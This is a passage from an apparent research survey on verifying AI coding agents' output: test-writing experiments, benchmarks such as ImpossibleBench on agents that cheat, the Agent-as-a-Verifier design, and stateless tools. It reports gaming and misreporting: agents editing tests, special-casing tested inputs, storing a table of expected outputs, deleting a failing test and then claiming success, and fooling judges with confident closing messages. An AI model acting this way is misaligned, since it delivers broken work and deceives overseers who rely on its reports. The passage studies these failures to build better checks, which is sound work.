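| Same model, before seeing code | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Same model, after seeing code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
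| Other provider, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

The first four numeric columns give the share of planted faults detected. The averages weight the three services equally. With 46 faults and five runs, 230 detections were possible. The builder's tests detected 196, the two-phase verifier on the same model 220, and the verifier from the other provider 197.

On the documents service, the builder correctly tied idempotency keys to the user in every run but never tested this. One planted fault tied the keys to the login session instead, and another did the same to the markers used to page through results. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-phase verifier detected them in 6 of 10 attempts. Of the three weaknesses of self-testing, only incomplete tests appeared in the experiment.

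Sion and April conclude that the first phase, which comes before the code, accounts for most of the detection. In the two-phase condition, 27 detections came only from the first phase, 7 only from the second, and 186 from both. But the second-phase verifier could see the first-phase tests, so it had little reason to repeat their work. When each phase ran on its own, the verifier that saw the code made slightly more detections, 216 against 209.

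The clearer benefit of starting from the specification was that it exposed ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The same-model verifier raised that question in 3 of 5 runs when it worked only from the specification, and in all 5 when it did both phases. Neither the builder nor the verifier that started from the code raised it. Any program has to do something with an empty key, and a verifier that reads the code first may take that behaviour as the answer.

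### Eleven faults against one

Before running the experiment, Sion and April registered the hypothesis that the two-phase verifier would detect more faults than the builder's tests. For each fault, they compared the two detection rates over the five runs. The verifier had the higher rate on 11 faults, the builder's tests had the higher rate on 1, and the rates were equal on 34.

The sign test drops the ties. If neither source of tests were better, each of the other 12 faults would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 possible outcomes. One of them has no heads and 12 have exactly one, so 13 outcomes are at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 in one direction, and another 13 in the other:

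*p* = 2 × (1 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.006.

The study had two registered hypotheses, so Sion and April applied Holm's correction, which doubles the smaller of two *p*-values and leaves the larger, here 0.006, unchanged. The smaller came from the other comparison, which split 13 to 0, giving a *p*-value of 2/8,192, or 0.0005 after doubling.

The 34 ties do not affect the *p*-value, but they limit the result's practical importance. The test supports the claim that the verifier usually does better where the two differ, but they differed on only about a quarter of the faults. Many ties arose because both sides had reached a ceiling. On the loans service, both detected the same 14 faults in every run and never detected the fifteenth. Harder faults might have produced a larger difference, or none.

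The coin-toss model also assumes the faults are independent, which is doubtful because two of them involve the same confusion between users and sessions. Seven of the 11 favourable faults came from the booking service. The faults in the documents service split 4 to 1, which alone gives *p* = 0.375.

A more serious problem is that Sion and April attribute the advantage to the fresh context, even though the verifier also did more work. It used 126,000 extra tokens per run and received altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, while the builder got neither. The verifier that never saw the code beat the builder by 13 detections without this feedback, but it also had a second round of effort. Sion and April did not test a builder that continued in its original session with the same budget and the same altered copies. Song's experiment on reviewers included a comparison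 of this kind, and the fresh context helped only modestly.

### Why one pair of models cannot settle the question of diversity

The second hypothesis was that changing the verifier's model would change detection, in either direction. Detection was worse with GPT-5.5, the verifier from the other provider. Sion and April caution that comparing only one pair of models cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests for these services, and it used little more than half as many tokens.

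A fairer design would have each model build programs and verify both its own and the other's. If Claude detected more faults regardless of which model built the program, its ability would explain the result. If each model did better at verifying the other's programs than its own, that would suggest the benefit comes from using different models.

Even that design would need programs with real mistakes. A different model is useful as a verifier mainly because it may catch misreadings that the builder's own model would repeat. The builder made none here, since all its final programs passed the visible and hidden tests. The planted faults came from Sion and April, Mistral and Qwen, so a Claude verifier had no Claude errors to overlook.

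The same success prevented Sion and April from measuring recall, the fraction of faulty programs reaching the release decision that the system blocks. No faulty program reached that decision, so the denominator was zero. Detection of planted faults is a good substitute for recall only if real faults resemble small edits to a correct program. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may get a whole feature wrong. That could be easier to notice than a small edit, or much harder if the verifier shares the misunderstanding.

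### Correct programs blocked, and a fault in the harness

Every program was correct, so any rejection was a false rejection. The release rule blocked a program if any test failed. Under that rule, the two-phase verifier blocked 14 of the 15 programs, the two single-phase verifiers blocked 13 and 11, and the verifier from the other provider blocked 4.

Most of this came from a mistake in the harness, the program that ran the tests. Python programmers often write one test function and attach a list of values for it to run through. Sion and April's harness called such functions without any values, so they crashed on every program, including the reference. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had counted as invalid. The mistake was discovered through a builder that received the crashes as counterexamples. The builder replied that the tests had been called without their arguments,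 and it left its correct program alone.

Sion and April kept the registered results, then repaired the harness and rescored the same tests. The split between the two-phase verifier and the builder became 11 to 0. The number of correct programs blocked fell to 8 for the two-phase verifier, 6 for each single-phase verifier and none for the other provider.

The remaining blocks came from tests with false expectations, which made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests. Even a low rate matters when a single failure blocks release. If 1% of tests are wrong, independently of one another, a suite of 50 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one wrong test. But a wrong test blocks a program only if the program's behavior differs from what the test expects, which is why the other provider's verifier had the highest rate of wrong tests yet blocked nothing after rescoring.

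Two programs stayed blocked even when Sion and April discarded every test that failed on the reference program. The tests blocking them required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification did not cover this case and the reference program accepted such passwords, so the bad tests looked valid. The trusted base therefore includes the reference program as well as the harness. Sion and April recommend that a harness reject evidence it cannot execute instead of reporting it as a failure, and that a human see which tests the builder disputes and why.

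### Agents that aim at the tests

Sion and April's builder did not exploit its visible tests, but its tasks were solvable. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when a task cannot be solved. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, they altered one expected answer, such as requiring a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another. No program can pass these tests without violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats.

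GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks drawn from real software repositories, but only 2.9% of those drawn from single-function puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, returned objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the same input could return two different outputs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off repository tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's edits had broken the test files, so the exact rates for the repository tasks are somewhat uncertain.

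Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also compared ways of restricting the agent. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special rules for the inputs they saw. Letting the agent stop and flag a faulty task reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting repository tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

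Rates vary widely among newer models. *ALEval*, a 2026 test of six models, used the conflicting puzzles and found rates of 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.4, but 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. When asked directly, Gemini and GPT-5.4 admitted every case, which may mean they misunderstood the task and had nothing to hide. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less on complex tasks.

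*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Sonnet 5.5, the builder in Sion and April's experiment, on puzzles whose tests contradict the specification. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off puzzles, each time by fitting its code to the false test, and none of 90 conflicting ones. The larger Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 one-off puzzles, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. Sonnet 5.5 therefore cheated often on the one-off puzzles, though it did not cheat on the solvable services in Sion and April's experiment.

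An instruction worked well here, unlike in Waites's experience with prompts. On 60 of the puzzles, adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 cases to 1. Even "This session is recorded" cut it to 6. Ghosh also had a separate session of Sonnet 5.5 judge the work, and it caught all 55 cheats in the main set. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that hidden tests added little to what a model acting as judge could detect in clear cases. This favours letting the verifier read the code at some point, since a special rule for one input is easy to see in the code, but tests that use other inputs may miss it. In the 2025 experiments, judges caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger repository tasks.

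The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use, where there is less incentive for it than in an impossible task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overstatement of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

### Larger programs and shared misreadings

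The services in Sion and April's experiment were also small. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with code size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap increased by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

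In one case, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure selected candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

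Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped results could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores looks like ordinary failure to build something difficult, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they made tests of combined features visible, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. The agents in these runs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are also older than Sion and April's builder.

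Neither benchmark isolates the case where an agent misreads a specification and writes tests from the same misreading, because both benchmarks supply the visible tests. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers gave agents a written requirement and a program, and asked for checks that would accept any program that met the requirement and reject any that broke it. The agents did not know whether the program was correct. On 100 tasks, the researchers compared the checks agents wrote after seeing a correct program with those they wrote after seeing a faulty one.

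Claude Opus 5's checks caught the fault in 66% of tasks when it had seen the correct program, but in only 33% when it had seen the faulty one. When its checks rejected the program it had seen, it usually decided that the checks were wrong and relaxed them. GPT-5.6-sol usually decided that the program was wrong, and its detection rate fell only from 83% to 78%. But its checks also rejected the correct program in 29% of tasks when it had seen the faulty one, compared with 4% when it had seen the correct one.

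These results support the worry behind Sion and April's third principle, that tests written after reading the code may inherit its errors. They also suggest that the verifier that started from the code did so well in Sion and April's experiment because every program it read was correct. Zhong, Chen and colleagues did not try the remedy of freezing a first set of tests before showing the code. A verifier that works from the specification can also misread it.

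## Six agents without memory and a program that decides the verdict

Sion and April's verifier interprets the specification, writes the tests and sets the expected results, so one misreading can affect all three. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among six agents and uses an ordinary program to decide the verdict.

Agent-as-a-Verifier is designed mainly for choosing among several attempts at one task, since agents often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The usual method is to have a model read the attempts and score them, but a score doesn't show what the model checked. Agent-as-a-Verifier instead produces a certificate for each attempt, which lists the attempt's claims, the checks they required, the evidence from each check and a verdict.

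### What each agent receives

The six agents are stateless, meaning each keeps no memory between calls and has only the information in the current call. They can still use tools that change files, unlike the stateless tools that a later section covers. The orchestrator holds all the state and passes structured data from one agent to the next, never a shared conversation.

| Agent | Job | What it receives | Tools |
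|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Breaks the attempt into claims | The task, the record of tool calls and the final answer, but no check results | Reading files |
| Compiler | Turns each claim into required checks | For intermediate claims, also the record and the files; for the final claim, only the task and metadata about the starting files | Reading files, but none for the final claim |
| Critic | Looks for missing or excessive checks | The claim, its checks and earlier objections | Reading files |
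| Oracle | Proposes a way to carry out a check | The check | Reading files, searching the web |
| Executor | Carries it out and stores the evidence | The procedure, the record and the files | Running commands, reading and writing files |
| Judger | Reviews the evidence | The check, the procedure and the result | Running commands, reading files |

In the main experiments, all six agents ran on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so they differed only in their instructions, tools and input. Shared memory would have removed much of that difference. For example, an extractor that remembered which checks had succeeded might list only the claims likely to pass. Sun and colleagues restrict what each agent sees to limit such hindsight and self-confirmation.

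None of the six agents can award a passing verdict. If an agent crashes or returns data in the wrong form, the orchestrator records a failure and never treats it as evidence. For instance, if an oracle crashes, the orchestrator doesn't conclude that the oracle found no way to carry out the check.

### One claim from extraction to evidence

Suppose the task is to copy every order from a spreadsheet into a database exactly once, and to keep the database under 10 MB if possible. An agent reports that it found 300 duplicate rows, removed them and saved the rest. The extractor turns this into three claims:

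- A: The spreadsheet contains 300 duplicate rows.
- B: No duplicates remain after the clean-up. (This relies on A.)
- F: The database contains every order exactly once.

F is the final claim, about what the agent delivered. The compiler reads the task and writes two checks for F: every order number in the spreadsheet must appear exactly once in the database, and the file should be under 10 MB. Only a violated "must" can refute the claim.

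The critic then tries to think of a case where these checks would give the wrong result. A database with all the order numbers but no prices would pass, so the compiler adds a check that compares the other columns. The critic can also object that a check is too strict. If the compiler had required the rows to stay in their original order, a correct database could fail. The compiler and critic have up to four rounds, and if an objection remains after the last one, the claim stays unverified.

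For each check, the oracle proposes a procedure, here a query that compares the two files. The executor runs it on a captured copy of the agent's files and saves the output. The judger evaluates whether the query would settle the check and whether the executor ran it faithfully, and can order up to three more runs. The result goes to the program that computes the verdict only after this review.

### Requirements from the task alone

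The compiler doesn't see the agent's account when it writes the requirements for F, because the account could narrow them. For example, an agent that had failed to copy some orders might describe its goal as making the supplied tests pass, and a compiler that accepted this description would check the tests but not count the orders.

Sun and colleagues did not test the system without this restriction. The best evidence for the restriction comes from SpecGuardBench, described in the previous section, where Claude Opus 5's checks caught a fault half as often when the model had seen the faulty program before writing the checks.

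Hiding the agent's account from a model that judges the finished work seems to matter less. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that falsely claimed to have completed requests. Judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Removing the message improved four of the five judges, but the best still rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one only 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly showed or hid a coding agent's final message and found no measurable effect on how often judges accepted failed work. These results concern verdicts, though, and the compiler decides what the verdict should depend on.

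Withholding information also does harm when the task doesn't state all the requirements. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 software designs, each paired with a conversation in which a developer had agreed what to build. A fresh reviewer found 94.8% of the decisions omitted from the document when it had the conversation and 62.4% when it had only the document. It found defects visible in the document about equally often either way. In a similar test, Song had given some reviewers the instructions that produced a piece of work, and they did no better than reviewers who saw only the work.

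A sensible compromise would give the compiler all of the user's requests, including those made in conversation, but leave out the agent's claims about its own success. This was easy in Sun and colleagues' experiments because each task came as a self-contained statement. In a long collaboration, someone has to separate the user's requests from the agent's claims.

### Evidence from the record and from the delivered state

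Each check specifies the minimum evidence needed to settle it. Record evidence, such as a logged command and its output, shows what happened during the work. What Sun and colleagues call "world" evidence comes from examining the state the agent delivered.

A log line that reads "11,700 orders saved" is good evidence that a program printed it, but a later command may have emptied the database. If a check requires evidence from the delivered state, the log can neither satisfy nor refute it. Other checks are about the past, such as whether the agent used a particular version of a package. For these, the log may be the only source of evidence, even though it also contains any misleading text that a tool printed.

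*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the delivered state can help. People judged 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. A program that read the application's state agreed with them on 113 attempts, and a model that read the actions and screenshots agreed on 95. In a typical error, the agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which is hard to see in a screenshot. But the comparison changes the grader as well as the evidence, and the programs had gone through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, they agreed with people on about 85% of attempts, against 79% for the model.

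In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues had to reconstruct the delivered state. They had only recordings of the attempts, so they reran the recorded commands and captured the resulting files. If a command depended on chance or on a website that had since changed, these files could differ from what the agent originally delivered.

### How the program computes the verdict

A check can end in one of four ways: it *holds*, or it is *refuted*, *unavailable* (impossible to carry out on the captured files) or *failed* (the check or its review did not finish properly). The program changes a result to *failed* if the evidence comes from the wrong place, or if it points to a refutation without being conclusive. It also treats a refuted "should" as *unavailable*, so that advice can't refute a claim. Then it looks up the claim's own verdict:

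| Results of the claim's checks | Own verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one refuted | REFUTED |
| All hold, and there is at least one | VERIFIED |
| All hold or are unavailable, with at least one unavailable | PARTIAL |
| Anything else, such as a failed check | UNVERIFIED |

An intermediate claim can't do better than the claims it relies on. With the order REFUTED < UNVERIFIED < PARTIAL < VERIFIED, the rule is

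verdict(*c*) = min(own verdict of *c*, verdicts of the claims *c* relies on).

The final claim keeps its own verdict, with two exceptions. VERIFIED becomes UNVERIFIED if all the evidence comes from the record. VERIFIED becomes SUPPORTED if some evidence comes from the delivered state but some is limited, for example because the executor could read a piece of code but not run it.

Now suppose the agent miscounted. The spreadsheet had 310 duplicates, not 300, but the agent's script removed all of them.

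| Claim | Own verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: There were 300 duplicates | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| B: No duplicates remain (relies on A) | VERIFIED | REFUTED |
| F: Every order is in the database once | VERIFIED | VERIFIED |

The database is right even though the explanation is wrong. Small changes in what the executor finds would change the verdict on F:

| What happens | Verdict on F |
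|---|---|
| The database is 12 MB | PARTIAL |
| The comparison runs out of time | UNVERIFIED |
| The only evidence is the agent's logged row count | UNVERIFIED |
| An order is missing | REFUTED |

The program chooses between attempts by ranking their verdicts on F, with SUPPORTED between VERIFIED and PARTIAL. A and B don't affect the rank, so an agent that invented the figure of 300 would rank as high as one that counted correctly, although its certificate would list the claim as refuted. This makes sense for picking a database, but in a research report the account is part of what the user wants, so the task would have to require the account to be accurate.

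*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) gives a cleaner test of a decision made by code. An agent could finish only if a program found valid tool results for every required answer and got the same value when it repeated the calculation. In 66 runs that started from unfinished work, the program never allowed an unsupported stop, while an existing controller allowed 40 and a model that read the whole record allowed 18. The model also blocked 21 of 66 runs that were ready to finish, and the program blocked none. But the tasks were synthetic, and the program received a trusted list of what each answer had to contain. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, a model has to write that list, so the list can contain a mistake before the code runs.

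The rule in the code can also be a bad one. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports on models that check whether citations are real by looking them up in several databases. A rule that flagged any citation missing from even one database wrongly flagged 73% of real citations. With the same lookups, requiring agreement between the databases before flagging a citation reduced this to 5% but missed more fake ones. Sun and colleagues' rule is similarly strict, because one mistaken refutation of a "must" is enough to reject a good attempt.

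### Choosing among five attempts

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They had five recorded attempts at each task. In 53 tasks the attempts had all passed or all failed, so the choice of attempt made no difference. The other 36 had mixed results.

For comparison, they used the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model reads two attempts at a time and scores both, and a small tournament picks the winner. The method's main refinement is to average all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids many of the ties that occurred in 27% of comparisons when the model gave ordinary whole-number scores.

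| Method | Model | Mixed tasks (of 36) | All tasks (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, without probabilities | gpt-5.6-luna | 24 | 74 |
| Scoring, with probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | gpt-5.6-luna | 30 | 80 |

The gain of six tasks comes from the comparison that uses the same model. In that comparison, the scoring method had to run without its main refinement, which needs probabilities that gpt-5.6-luna doesn't provide. The gain over the best published version, which used a different model, is about two tasks.

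Sun and colleagues don't report the wins and losses behind the six-task gain, which could be six wins and no losses (sign test, *p* = 0.03) or eight wins and two losses (*p* = 0.11).

The paper's treatment of ties is a bigger problem. A task counts as a success if a passing attempt is among the top-ranked ones, so a verifier that gave all five attempts the same rank would succeed on all 36 mixed tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier has only five verdicts, so ties are likely unless the tie-break separates the attempts. The paper describes the tie-break as the number of violated "should" checks in one place, the share of the final claim's checks that passed in another, and the share of checks that passed across the whole claim graph in a third. Picking at random among tied attempts would give a fairer result, which could be lower than 30.

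### Six misses and a stronger model

In two of the six tasks the system got wrong, it verified a failed attempt because it checked the attempt against the agent's own work. For example, one agent had repaired a damaged database, and the checks compared its answer with the repaired copy. In two others, the system read the task too literally and refuted the only attempt that had passed. One task named three permitted software libraries, and the verifier rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python. In the last two, the executor could not run the decisive checks. One check needed an image-recognition model that would not run in the sandbox.

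Sun and colleagues rejudged some attempts with another model, gpt-5.6-terra, in all six roles. It corrected some errors but repeated the mistakes about the repaired database and `sys`. Both models may be prone to these errors, or the way the system divides the work may make them more likely.

One of the corrections is less reassuring than it looks, because it depended on an item missing from the record. The task was to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. The agent saved the wrong one, and gpt-5.6-luna verified it by relying on the agent's own ranking. The second model gave the attempt only PARTIAL, which Sun and colleagues credit to its more cautious requirements. But those requirements covered only what the record reported and what the file contained, and all the checks that could run held. If the missing item had been there and its check had held, the rules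 would have passed the wrong answer.

The separation between agents may also have been incomplete. The system can run on two backends, one of which gives each agent only the tools its role allows. The experiments used the other, where the tool limits were only instructions in the prompt. Waites's agents often ignored such instructions. A sandbox did cut off the network for the agents that gathered evidence, and the orchestrator still chose what to put in each agent's context.

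Sun and colleagues quote one requirement from the document-ranking task as "rank 5 is line 14, with cosine 0.546". But those numbers come from the agent's attempt, so a compiler given only the task couldn't have included them. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps its description is imprecise, or perhaps an agent read something it shouldn't have.

### The eigenvalue program

The benchmark gave one attempt full marks, but the verifier refuted it. The task was to write a program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a standard library does. An eigenvector **v** of a matrix *M* is a direction that the matrix only stretches, so *M***v** = λ**v**, where the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. The program's answers had to satisfy this equation to within a small tolerance.

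For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the program used the eigenvector (*b*, λ − *a*) whenever *b* was not zero. The formula is algebraically correct, but it fails if λ and *a* are so close that the computer, with its limited precision, stores them as the same number.

The executor tested 4,083 matrices and found one where this happens. Its first row was about (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and its second was (−0.53, 0.93). The true difference between λ and *a* was less than 1, but the computer's format can only represent numbers as large as these at intervals of about 67 million. The program therefore calculated λ − *a* = 0 and returned the vector (−1, 0). The second entry of *M***v** is then 0.53, but the second entry of λ**v** is 0. Another formula, (λ − *d*, *c*), and the standard library both give correct answers for this matrix.

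The benchmark missed the fault because its two correctness tests used the same random seed and so covered only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generated 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the evidence is mixed. The agent kept the faulty formula even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. But the program worked on thousands of ordinary matrices, and the counterexample combines numbers that differ by a factor of about 10²⁴, so this could equally be a numerical bug that the agent didn't take seriously. The certificate is useful either way, because anyone can run the counterexample. The case also complicates the benchmark results, which treat the faulty program as correct and so could penalise a verifier for rejecting it.

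### Checking while the agent works

In a second experiment, the verifier ran alongside an agent that was still working. The agent submitted its own claims as it went, so the system didn't need to extract them from a finished record. The agent also received any refutations, with their counterexamples. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue, up to three times per final claim.

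| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash faulty software) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

In one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for its numerical checks to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent then corrected it.

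Each agent attempted each task only once. A sign test gives *p*-values of 0.25, 0.052 and 0.057 for the three benchmarks. Across all three, the split is 30 tasks to 9, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.001, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Extra effort is a more likely explanation. The verifier increased the running time roughly tenfold, and Sun and colleagues did not give the agent without the verifier a similar amount of extra computation. That agent might also have improved if it had simply had to reconsider its answer three times. CyberGym is the better comparison because both versions had two hours per task and neither had to continue after it tried to stop. However, the version with the verifier could still use more computation within that limit.

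### Free checks and paid judgments

Many of the failures that an elaborate verifier catches may not need a model at all. Afoud and Wu designed VReAct, whose controller and restricted judges appeared in the first section, to measure this. They set four conditions for a check:

1. It is external, so the component that made the work doesn't judge it.
2. It is binding, so the agent cannot overrule a rejection.
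3. It applies to one level of the task, such as the original request, the plan or a single step, which shows where to repair a fault.
4. It allows only a fixed number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

Each check can have two parts. A "gate" is ordinary code that makes no model calls and looks for definite faults, such as an empty answer or a place name where the answer should be a person. A "judge" is a model that answers a question no gate can, and it receives only work that has passed the gates.

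In the pilot, a small model answered questions that required it to connect facts from several documents. Gates, which are free to run, rejected work 24 times, and 8 of these rejections led to a different answer that the system then accepted. Judges rejected work 3 times, which led to one such correction.

This is weaker evidence against judges than it sounds. Three versions of the system used gates, with 27 runs in total, while only one used judges, with 7 runs. Gates and judges both led to one correction for every three rejections. The judge was also the same small model that had produced the work, which Afoud and Wu admit meets the wording of the first condition but not its purpose. Sun and colleagues' verifier has the same weakness when it uses the agent's own model.

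The pilot's ten questions were also only five different questions, each asked twice. The best version behaved identically both times, so its eight correct answers came from four questions.

The plan judge rejected all five plans it saw because they could not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. This mistake happened to help, because the system then worked without a plan. Runs without a plan succeeded 12 times out of 15, compared with 1 out of 12 for runs that followed one.

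The judge successfully corrected only one answer, which consisted of a placeholder. Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate to catch such answers in three lines of code. They recommend using judges during development, writing a gate for any fault that keeps recurring, and saving judges in the finished system for errors of meaning. Those errors became more common in informal trials with larger models, which gave fluent answers that the documents didn't support. The judge rejected some of these answers after every gate had passed them.

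## Stateless tools and signed receipts for tool calls

The agents in Sun and colleagues' verifier keep no memory between calls, but some can write files, which can serve as memory outside the agent. A designer can prevent this by giving agents only stateless tools. A stateless tool's output depends only on its arguments, and running the tool changes nothing.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new wording of its payment reminders gets more customers to pay on time. It has tried both wordings on 20 separate batches of customers and keeps the results in a fixed archive. An agent has one tool, `compare`, which takes a batch number and returns a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in that batch if the wording had no effect. `compare(13)` always returns 0.03, regardless of who calls it or when.

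### What stateless tools prevent and make possible

If the tool kept its results in a shared spreadsheet, the agent could alter the figure for an earlier batch or leave a note there for the agent that reviews the work. Over many calls, it could also build up resources such as saved passwords, copies of code, or programs that keep running. A stateless tool prevents all of this because it keeps nothing after the call ends.

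Because the output depends only on the arguments, another party can also replay any call exactly. A checker who doubts the figure for batch 13 can run `compare(13)` again. With the spreadsheet, the checker would have to restore its original contents and repeat every earlier call in order.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this on simulated tools. Most of them generated results with a random number generator seeded with the call's arguments, so the same arguments gave the same results. Gurram replayed all 10,396 successful recorded calls to these tools and got the same output every time, except for dates in weather forecasts, which came from the computer's clock. The calendar tool's answers, however, could depend on what another agent had just booked, because several runs shared its data at once. For that tool, Gurram had to rely on the answers recorded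 at the time.

Stateless tools can still be powerful. A tool that runs any program in a sealed, temporary environment and then deletes the environment can be stateless, but an agent can use it to compute almost anything.

### An agent as a function of what it may see

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole agent. Each agent sees one slice of the system's data and can only propose changes. A central program tries each proposal on a copy of the data and adopts it only if the changed copy satisfies every rule. For example, if one agent wants to spend $45,000 and another wants to spend $60,000 from a $100,000 budget, either purchase fits the budget, but agents acting independently could make both and overspend. The central program takes the proposals one at a time and refuses whichever comes second.

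Formally, an agent with role *r* is a function:

proposed action = α*ᵣ*(slice*ᵣ*, ω).

The slice is the data the role may see. ω stands for every response from outside, including the model's outputs, tool results and human decisions. The function has no input for messages from other agents, so one agent can influence another only through an approved change to data that both can see. A shared free-text field could still carry a message.

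Sterling proves that an agent proposes the same action in any two situations where its slice and ω are the same. The proof is short because a function always returns the same output for the same inputs. The difficulty lies mostly in ω, which includes what the agent's tools return. Suppose one agent's search tool stores its queries and another agent's search tool suggests them. Information now passes between the agents, but the theorem still holds because it only compares cases in which the second agent received the same suggestions. The proof therefore assumes that tools are stateless. Sterling rules out such search tools by requiring every tool to work only from the agent's slice, and relies on separate software to enforce this while the system runs.

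Fixing ω determines the whole run. Sterling's log has one entry per decision, recording the proposal, the time, the outcome and any rule that blocked the proposal. An auditor can rebuild the data from the approved proposals, but can't rerun an agent without ω, which the log doesn't contain. Full replay also requires saving each response from a model or tool. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent program that also runs deterministically once the model's replies are fixed, and they proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean.

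### Searches, databases and clocks

Many useful tools are not stateless. A web search can return different pages an hour later, and the answer to a database query depends on every earlier change to the database. The usual remedy is to make the hidden input an explicit argument. For example, the agent searches a snapshot of the web from a stated date. The orchestrator can also supply the time and any random seed as arguments.

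For tools that change state, the orchestrator can restore a snapshot before each run. The training environments in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) include a restore operation for this, and they keep snapshots as evidence when a task changes state.

Snapshots take up space, so a record often holds only a digest, a short value computed from the content. Changing one character changes the digest, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same digest. If a web page later changes, the digest shows that the current page differs from the one the agent read. Nobody can recover the old text from the digest, so someone still has to keep a copy. Whoever makes and stores that copy becomes part of the trusted base.

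A system can also store a tool's response and play it back. This shows what the agent saw, but it doesn't test whether the tool would produce that response from the source.

### What the restriction leaves open

Even if every tool is stateless and correct, an agent can give a false picture of what it found. In the reminder example, it could do so in four ways:

| Problem | Example | What can expose it |
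|---|---|---|
| Invented call | The agent never runs `compare` and reports *p* = 0.03 | A log of the calls |
| Chosen argument | The task asks about batch 4, but the agent runs batch 13 | Comparing the arguments with the task |
| Misreported result | The tool returns 0.30 and the agent writes 0.03 | Comparing the report with the logged output |
| Selective reporting | The agent runs all 20 batches and reports only batch 13 | A complete list of the calls |

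### How often agents report calls they never made

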